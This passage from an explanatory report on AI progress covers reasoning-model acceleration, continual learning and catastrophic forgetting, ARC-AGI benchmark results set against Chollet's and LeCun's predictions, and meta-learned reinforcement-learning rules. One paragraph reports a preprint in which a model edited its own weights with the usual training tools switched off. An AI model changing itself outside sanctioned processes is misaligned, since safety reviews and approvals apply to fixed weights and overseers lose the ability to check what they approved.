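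A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which allows for a jump between them. This approach fit best on three of four measures: the capabilities index, a maths index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On these measures, reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained them for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

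Even a perfect match in timing would not show that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress. Over the same few months, developers used more compute for reinforcement learning, let models write much longer chains of thought, and used more compute for each answer. They also kept improving their base models, so a reasoning model from 2025 differs from an ordinary model from 2023 in many other ways. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover maths and programming, where developers had concentrated their efforts. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train the same base model with and without reinforcement learning and give both versions the same compute per answer. The comparison of Claude models comes closest, but it covers only one pair of models and depends on the assumption that they share a base.

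A tenfold compute-equivalent gain raises scores once, and they keep rising faster only if developers keep increasing the compute for reinforcement learning or improving their recipes. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out that compute for reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would soon reach the total compute available for training.

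Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 4 per cent of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would use all of the training compute in about seven months. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the total, and any further speed-up would have to come from better training methods.

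## What a model can learn after training ends

All the training described so far happens before a developer releases the model. The weights usually stay fixed after that, so anything the system learns in use has to be stored outside them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes a deployed system as a pair (θ, s). The weights are θ, and s is what the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved skills. Continual learning, which means learning that goes on during use and preserves earlier learning, could change either part. With frozen weights, an update changes only s:

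(θ, s now) → (θ, s next)

Researchers disagree about whether changing s is enough.

### Why developers freeze the weights

Each weight contributes to many abilities, so an update that improves one can damage another. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, it gives the right answer, 2, for the input (1, 1). The next training example has input (1, 0) and answer 3. Gradient descent on that example changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and stops when w₁ reaches 3. The model now gives 4 for the input (1, 1). When a model loses a whole skill this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

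Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, so the model forgot even though it had room for both. Training on the two examples together would find those weights. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old data with new, a method called replay, but they must have kept the old data and must pay to train on it again. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars.

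Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less compute than updating all of a model's weights, because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. According to the news outlet Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

Some reasons for freezing a model's weights would remain even if a better learning algorithm ended forgetting. A model that learned from every conversation could also learn from malicious users. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that companies would need ways to protect privacy, audit updates and reverse bad ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights. After an update, someone would have to check the model again.

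### When a network stops being able to learn

A network that keeps training can also get worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues, a University of Alberta group that includes Sutton, tested for it with a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes of image, such as cats and houses, from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The same network trained on 1,200 images for each task and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant the network was losing its ability to learn.

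On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The same pattern appeared with many architectures, optimisers and settings.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five more at a time. It kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline in accuracy. The earlier training helped at first, but by the end the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100.

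The most severe failure occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its environment had not changed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode.

Inside the failing networks, many units had stopped responding and others had become too similar to each other. Random starting weights give a network a variety of units to build on, and long training gradually uses up that variety. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds some of it back. It is ordinary training with one extra step. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running measure of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

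utility(next) = 0.99 · utility(now) + 0.01 · |output| · Σ|outgoing weights|

Every so often, the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. But they also give it a utility of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while (1,000 updates in the second experiment). In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that experiment. Combined with slight L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, the algorithm also let the simulated ant keep improving.

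With L2 regularisation alone, accuracy kept rising over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. Dohare and colleagues conclude that deep networks do not inherently lose plasticity, although networks trained with the standard methods they tested do.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the team could not afford a systematic study of large ones. In their experiments, larger networks lost less plasticity on a test with handwritten digits, and developers of language models already use weight decay, which has a similar effect to L2 regularisation. But Adam and normalisation, which are also standard in language models, made the problem worse in the experiments. Plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a model that gets a few large updates could avoid it. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) treats forgetting and plasticity loss in language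 models as parts of one process, in which each update disturbs existing behaviour and changes the effect of later updates.

### A learning procedure that nobody wrote

Released models learn from their prompts. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a large language model often does that task better, as researchers showed with GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3's designers wrote no procedure for this, but they trained a transformer to predict text, and in many texts earlier examples help to predict later ones.

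Attention can do the same calculation as a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with answers y₁, y₂ and so on, and we want a rule of the form answer = w · x. If w starts at zero, one gradient step on half the squared error gives

w = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input q is η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · q). Now take a simplified attention layer. It compares a query q with a key kᵢ at each earlier position and adds up the values vᵢ found there, each multiplied by how well its key matches:

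output = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

If the keys are the inputs and the values are the answers multiplied by η, the two formulas are identical. With the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, and η = 1, both give 5 for the new input (1, 1). The network's weights haven't changed, but its output is the same as the prediction from an updated w.

Ordinary attention also passes the match scores through a softmax. In the example, both keys match equally well, so each answer gets a share of one half and the output is the average, 2.5. An average also solves a regression problem, since it is the number with the smallest weighted squared distance from the values. *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025), describes in-context learning in transformers as solving a regression problem in this way.

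In some recurrent models, the designers did write the inner learning rule. DeltaNet, discussed earlier for its ability to track swaps, has a memory matrix M that should return the value v when it receives the key k. Each token causes one gradient step on half the squared error:

M(next) = M(now) − β(M(now)k − v)kᵀ

Researchers have established that large models learn from examples in a prompt, but are much less certain that transformers do so by anything like gradient descent. The calculation above uses weights we chose by hand for one simplified layer. In real text, an input and its answer are separate tokens, so earlier layers would first have to combine them. A pretrained model may instead already know the task and need the examples only to recognise it. For example, three English sentences with their French translations can show a model that the task is translation, but they are too few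 to teach it French. Answers would improve with more examples under either explanation, so the improvement can't show which is right.

In-context learning matters to the question of design limits because designers do not write its procedure directly. They write the training algorithm, which changes the weights, and the weights then determine which earlier examples the model treats as similar to the current problem and how it uses them. In-context learning can need far fewer examples than gradient descent on the weights, and further training can improve it without any change to the training algorithm. The architecture still limits in-context learning, and whatever the model learns this way is lost when the session ends unless the system saves it.

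### Notes, prompts and weight updates compared

The simplest way for a model to keep what it learns after training is to write it down. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with various memory systems over 346 rounds of tasks, and every model scored higher with each system than with no memory. But when an agent program already kept its own notes, adding a separate memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

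*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. In another, it had to learn facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, without losing the facts that hadn't changed.

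| Type of method | What it changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Written instructions | Learns quickly but loses much of the gain on the next subject |
| Self-distillation | Weights | Accumulates knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing old facts |
| Context compression | A small add-on or temporary weight changes | Little improvement on new tasks |
| Online reinforcement learning | Weights | Best at updating facts but sensitive to noisy rewards |

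The self-distillation method SDFT was the only one to finish all three subjects with scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on new material while pulling its predictions towards those of the previous version. This pull probably also explains why SDFT has trouble with outdated facts, because the previous version still predicts the old answer.

GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent. After GEPA went on to rewrite the prompt for biology questions, nearly all of that gain disappeared. The model's weights never changed, so freezing them doesn't prevent forgetting. A developer could save a separate prompt for each subject, but the system would then have to recognise which prompt a new problem needs.

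Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) report a clearer advantage for weight updates in *CLaaS*, though on only one adversarial task. Agents that updated their weights did better on later scenarios and forgot less than agents that learned in context. Replaying stored attempts was critical for learning from a small amount of experience.

### Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues propose a design between a frozen model and one that constantly retrains. They describe the transformer as having two extreme rates of change. Attention adapts to every token, while the feedforward blocks, which store long-term knowledge, never change after pretraining. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

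"Nested Learning" proposes a "continuum memory system," which replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals as the model reads. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but lose what they learned sooner. Hope, the paper's full architecture, puts this chain after a memory module that generates its own training targets and learning rates.

The largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. Removing the chain of memories lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so it accounted for only a small part of that lead. Hope also solved parity and other state-tracking tasks on which the transformer failed. The transformer was still better at recalling details from a text, scoring 67.3 to Hope's 41.9 on one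 test.

For the continual-learning tests, the team added the new memory blocks to existing Llama 3 models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, a model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang one after the other from its input, then translate both into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language separately, but when the model had to learn both, its scores fell almost to the level it had reached in pretraining. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores ordinary in-context learning had achieved on one language at a time.

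These results are promising, but they come from short series of tasks, not months of use. *Proteus* (2026), a follow-up that modifies how such memories activate, still uses models with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They see it as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. The two-weight example at the start of this section shows a different cause, in which training overwrites old knowledge even though there is room for both. Better algorithms could completely prevent this overwriting, but not the forgetting caused by limited capacity.

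### Systems that already update their weights

Some companies have started to update models based on how they are used, but in batches. The startup Trajectory, whose customers include the legal AI company Harvey, updates its models once a week and leaves them fixed in between, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*. Waiting a week may not matter for many business tasks, though critics could say that this isn't true continual learning.

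Batch updates can also teach a model about recent events. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which another language model turns each event into news articles, questions and sample answers for further training. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have seen in pretraining. Llama 3.1 answered 73.7 per cent of questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 63.3 per cent with one of the best alternative methods. For exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, looking up the answer in a database worked better.

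In a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, an open model with 27 billion weights reportedly edited some of them directly, with the usual training tools switched off (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the eight reported sessions, the model withdrew its edit. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show that such gains can accumulate, as continual learning requires.

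### Whether continual learning needs a new design

Sutton now works on this problem at Oak Lab, a company he founded in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Sutton and Javed hope to build an agent that runs on just 20 watts.

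The hypothesis is a good argument for continuing to learn, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't show that, because they tested plasticity, and the second one deliberately kept training on old classes to avoid forgetting. A small change to standard training was enough to preserve plasticity in those experiments, which is in some tension with his statement, quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas". He may still be right that other abilities he wants, such as planning in real time, need such ideas.

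Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) say in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". This is true of the weights but ignores what models learn in context. Their main complaint is that human experts choose the data, objectives and training stages. They propose an architecture in which System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls when to use each and what to learn from.

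System M would automate much of what this report calls the training recipe. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, developing it would involve optimising it over millions of simulated lifetimes and rewarding agents that learn quickly in unpredictable surroundings. This would require simulators that run faster than real time and have realistic physics and social behaviour. The System M paper offers a high-level roadmap, so it can't yet show that the design would learn better than current ones.

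Others expect current designs to be enough. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Transformer also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". The quoted remarks don't include that evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. The published results from that year fall short of this, since no method in the eight-way comparison handled every kind of change well.

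Models with frozen weights have kept getting better at long tasks, which strengthens the case for scaling. As Patel states that case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, new employees often take six months to become productive, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context might not need to change its weights.

Patel himself doubts this will work. Reinforcement learning is effective when thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point, as they can with a software project. Nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision mattered, and the result may take months or years to arrive. He also argues that a context that grows with every user isn't practical, and that moving knowledge into the weights compresses it, which helps a model generalise. He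 estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a lab's compute now goes to running models for users, and the experience does little to improve the models.

The objection about elections and court cases is mainly about sample efficiency, so updating the weights more often would not answer it. If the algorithm needs a thousand similar lawsuits to learn from, a model retrained every night would still learn very little from one. Synapse suggests a partial solution, since a model can turn one event into many training examples. But Synapse starts from a known outcome and teaches facts about it. After a lost case, the system would first have to work out which of hundreds of decisions was the mistake, and rewriting the record won't help if it doesn't contain that information.

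## Limits predicted for language models and what happened

Years ago, critics predicted that the way language models work would limit them, and two of the best-known predictions can now be checked against results. François Chollet said that language models retrieve patterns from their training data and can't adapt to new tasks. Yann LeCun said that errors compound when a model writes one token at a time, so its long answers are bound to go wrong.

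### Chollet's argument and the first ARC benchmark

In Chollet's view, a model that just runs its fixed weights can only retrieve the patterns it was trained on and interpolate between them. A bigger model with more data would know more patterns but still fail on a simple task unlike any it had seen.

In 2019 he released ARC-AGI-1 to test this. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and people take about 30 seconds on average.

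For several years the results supported him. The winner of the 2020 competition scored about 20 per cent with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score stayed at around 34 per cent. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports a best score of 55.5 per cent in a later competition, whose organisers took the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist".

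OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the tasks that same winter. It had no limit on compute, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost at about $346,000. The best competition entries had also adapted to each new task through test-time training, which briefly trains the model's weights on the task's examples.

Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, now accepts that reasoning models can adapt to some extent. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keeps the original claim only for "base LLMs", meaning models that answer without extended reasoning. Those still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This narrower claim fits the theory that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. LeCun similarly objected in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* that language models use a fixed number of computational steps, while reasoning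 needs a variable number. Chain of thought lets a model vary the number of steps it uses.

### ARC-AGI-2 and training for the test

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder, so people need about five minutes per task. At its launch in March 2025, eWeek listed scores of 0.0 to 1.3 per cent for several leading models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the scores for late 2025.

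| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best model | About 3% |
| Late 2025 | Competition winner, a small model with limited compute | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that repeatedly revises its answers | 54% |
| July 2026 | Best score verified by ARC Prize | 92.5% |

The foundation doubts that all of this progress came from better adaptation. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover the possible tasks so densely that little in the test would be new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of integers and correctly used ARC's colours for them, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor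 its colours.

The model had clearly seen ARC data, so its high scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than they look. But the public tasks had been online for years, so its knowledge of the colour code does not establish that it had trained on millions of imitations, and the foundation has not shown that the scores are worthless.

It also replaced its old claim with a narrower one: reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about the field and answers can be checked exactly. It said human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

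### Games without instructions

The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests adaptation with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by playing. Most of the games are private, and the designers deliberately made these unlike the public ones. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory.

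The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human number of actions for each level comes from a typical player who finished it, and the designers cap the credit an AI gets for using fewer. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. An AI that finishes only the first three of five levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10 per cent, for the game.

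Because the scoring uses a square, a system can make some progress and still score low. The human score of 100 per cent means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent by ARC Prize's revised figures. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same private games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

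### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A harness also determines what the model can still read on its next turn.

In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and carries them forward, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI uses both features in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

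OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping its reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

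For Astra, the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard score compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The 7.8 came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7.

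Some harnesses contain human solutions. In an early test, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0.0 on another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap reflects what the system could retain between moves.

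With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. The result also complicates the usual comparison of sample efficiency, because Astra needed far more text than a person to become capable but then learned these games from less experience than people did.

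However, the measure counts only moves in the game, not how much thinking they take. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 per game, while human testers earned about $13 per attempt. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

Even with these reservations, the claim that language models can't adapt to new tasks is hard to defend, because a system that only retrieved stored solutions would not work out the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people.

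### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and feed each token back in as input. LeCun argued that this makes long answers unreliable. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

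With e = 0.01 and n = 500, the probability of a correct answer is 0.99^500 = 0.0066, or less than 1 per cent. Better training can lower e, but the same problem then appears in longer answers. With e = 0.0001, an answer of 500 tokens is correct 95 per cent of the time, but one of 50,000 tokens is correct less than 1 per cent of the time. PPC Land, a trade publication, quotes the formula from LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University. In posts reproduced in the Japanese note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

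The algebra in LeCun's formula is correct. His slides state the assumption that errors are independent, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The formula's more important assumption is that every error is permanent, so an answer that has gone wrong can never become right again. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that if a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better, LeCun's formula describes the wrong system.

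A small change to the formula illustrates the difference. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong notices and corrects its mistake with probability r at each token. The probability that it is on the right track after n tokens becomes

P = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)^n

When r is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. When r is above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer, so P approaches r/(e + r) instead of zero.

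| Chance of correction per token (r) | On track after 500 tokens, if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

Reasoning models correct themselves while still generating text one token at a time. They can write "that can't be right" and start again, and the final answer need not contain the mistake. If a model can run code, a failed test can also reveal an error it had missed.

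LeCun's formula also predicts that longer answers are less reliable, but reasoning models often do better when they can write more, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a more extreme case, Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. This is one demonstration by the developer, but it involved constant testing and review, which can correct errors that the formula assumes are permanent.

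The argument still partly applies where errors are hard to notice or impossible to undo. A model that gets an obscure date wrong may have nothing to check it against, and an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't undo it. In those cases r is close to zero, and long chains of actions remain risky.

### Where LeCun stands now

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models, which predict how an environment will change. In July 2026, he said that language models handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they work for coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields is essentially symbol manipulation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the older argument, because (1 − e)^n applies to a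 program or a proof at least as much as to a conversation.

LeCun's main claim is now about the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that for video and industrial sensors, language models are "completely useless, essentially". He cites the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. He also told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

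Taken literally, the second claim is false, because Astra could not have beaten the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 without predicting what its moves would do. ARC Prize found that Astra kept a compact record of objects and rules, in a notation it made up as it played. But the model receives the games as grids of symbols, so LeCun could reply that he expects language models to do well on this kind of input.

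Robots are a better test. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November 2026, against 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for Anthropic's previous version, according to Hindustan Times. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. "Completely useless" is therefore too strong, although a simulator leaves out much of what makes real homes difficult. LeCun's approach has also had early results. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer. Neither result shows which approach would do better on the same physical task.

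### Architecture or training recipe

The properties that Chollet and LeCun blamed were still there when the limits fell. As far as outsiders know, leading language models are still mostly transformers, still generate one token at a time and still run with fixed weights. If these properties by themselves made a limit unavoidable, no change in training could have removed it. (Companies don't publish their full designs, so some changes of architecture may have gone unnoticed.)

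Developers also added reinforcement learning on checked answers, let models reason for far longer, gave them tools and improved how they keep information between steps. The record is therefore much weaker evidence against limits of a training recipe. ARC scores rose little between 2020 and early 2024 despite enormous growth in pretraining, then rose quickly once the recipe changed. Chollet can reasonably count this as support for his view that scaling pretraining would not be enough. Nobody has since trained a model the old way with 2026 levels of compute, so we can't be sure that the old recipe would still fail.

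One could also object that a transformer with a long chain of thought, a managed memory and a code interpreter is no longer the same architecture. This is partly right, because the extra steps expand what the whole system can compute. But LeCun's remedy was to abandon token-by-token generation, and the systems that overcame the problem still generate text that way.

The failed predictions are a poor guide to how many others will fail. Once a famous benchmark exists, developers can train for it and easily track their scores. Vaguer predictions, such as those about originality or understanding, don't get such a clear test.

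### Predictions that still stand

Chollet's narrow claim about models that answer immediately has not been refuted so far. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none, but it had many turns in each game and could build on its earlier ones.

His claim that reasoning models depend on existing knowledge of a field looks weaker after ARC-AGI-3, where such knowledge was of little use. His claim that they also need answers that can be checked exactly has held up better, since the games have definite winning conditions and reasoning models have improved far more at mathematics than at creative writing. In early 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation said that efficient, paradigm-shifting innovation was "still well outside our reach." That statement has had no comparable test, because the foundation is still looking for a way to test open-ended innovation.

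Models also still need far more training text than people do, and no published method lets them learn reliably from months of use.

LeCun's prediction about the physical world still holds in practice, because nobody sells a robot that can do general housework. Progress is fastest where the surroundings are controlled. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A robot on a production line handles the same few parts all day, whereas a household robot would meet new objects and layouts in every home.

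## When AI systems improve their own learning algorithms

People designed nearly all the learning algorithms discussed above, much of it by trial and error. Computers can now do some of the search for better algorithms. If they become good enough at it, a limit caused by a poor design might last only until a computer finds a better one. So far, though, people have decided what the computers may change and how to score the results, and those decisions restrict what a search can find.

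### A learning rule that a machine found

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers often adapt algorithms from other kinds of machine learning for reinforcement learning, even though these algorithms don't suit it well. This makes reinforcement learning a natural place to look for better learning algorithms.

Normally a person writes the update rule. For example, DQN, which DeepMind developed for Atari games, trains a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each move, the rule adjusts the prediction towards the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next situation.

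Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described DiscoRL in *Nature*. It replaces that kind of formula with a second neural network, the meta-network. The meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so the search can determine what is worth predicting.

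The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from its targets. A large population of agents uses it to learn different games, and the computer measures how well they play after their updates. It then uses calculus to find how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' later rewards. These effects form the meta-gradient, and adjusting the weights to follow it gradually turns a random learning rule into a good one.

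A toy version has an agent with one weight, θ, and a rule with one adjustable number, φ:

θ(next) = θ(now) + φ · s

Suppose θ starts at 0, the signal s is 2, and the reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. With φ = 0.5, the agent moves θ to 1 and gets a reward of −4. The derivative of the reward with respect to φ is −2 · (1 − 3) · 2 = 8, so a larger φ would have helped. A step of 0.01 times that derivative raises φ to 0.58. A new agent, also starting at θ = 0, moves θ to 1.16 and gets a reward of −3.39. DiscoRL uses a network in place of φ, and the agents' rewards depend on many updates in a row.

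The idea had worked before on a smaller scale. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) found a learning rule by training only on toy environments, and agents using it could still learn to play Atari games to some extent. The training also produced a substitute for value functions, the predictions of future reward that algorithms like DQN depend on.

The DiscoRL team first used 57 Atari games to find a rule called Disco57. It then added two more collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, to find Disco103. That search used 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*.

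Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which were not used to find it, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing algorithms or performed competitively on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more weights and training data than those used in the search, and it improved as the search included more games and a wider variety of them. Some of its unlabelled predictions corresponded to upcoming large rewards and to how random the agent's choices would soon be.

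People still chose the games, the agents' networks, the information the meta-network could read, and the use of gradient descent for both the agents and the search. The search found only the rule that turns experience into targets, which is one central part of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### How far a discovered rule carries over

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) states that Disco103 matches or surpasses human-designed learning rules on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Of these benchmarks, only Crafter was not used to develop Disco103.

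Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried Disco103 on small networks that read a short list of numbers instead of images. These agents trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in DiscoRL's published Atari tests.

| Task | Average score with Disco103 | Average score with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
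| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
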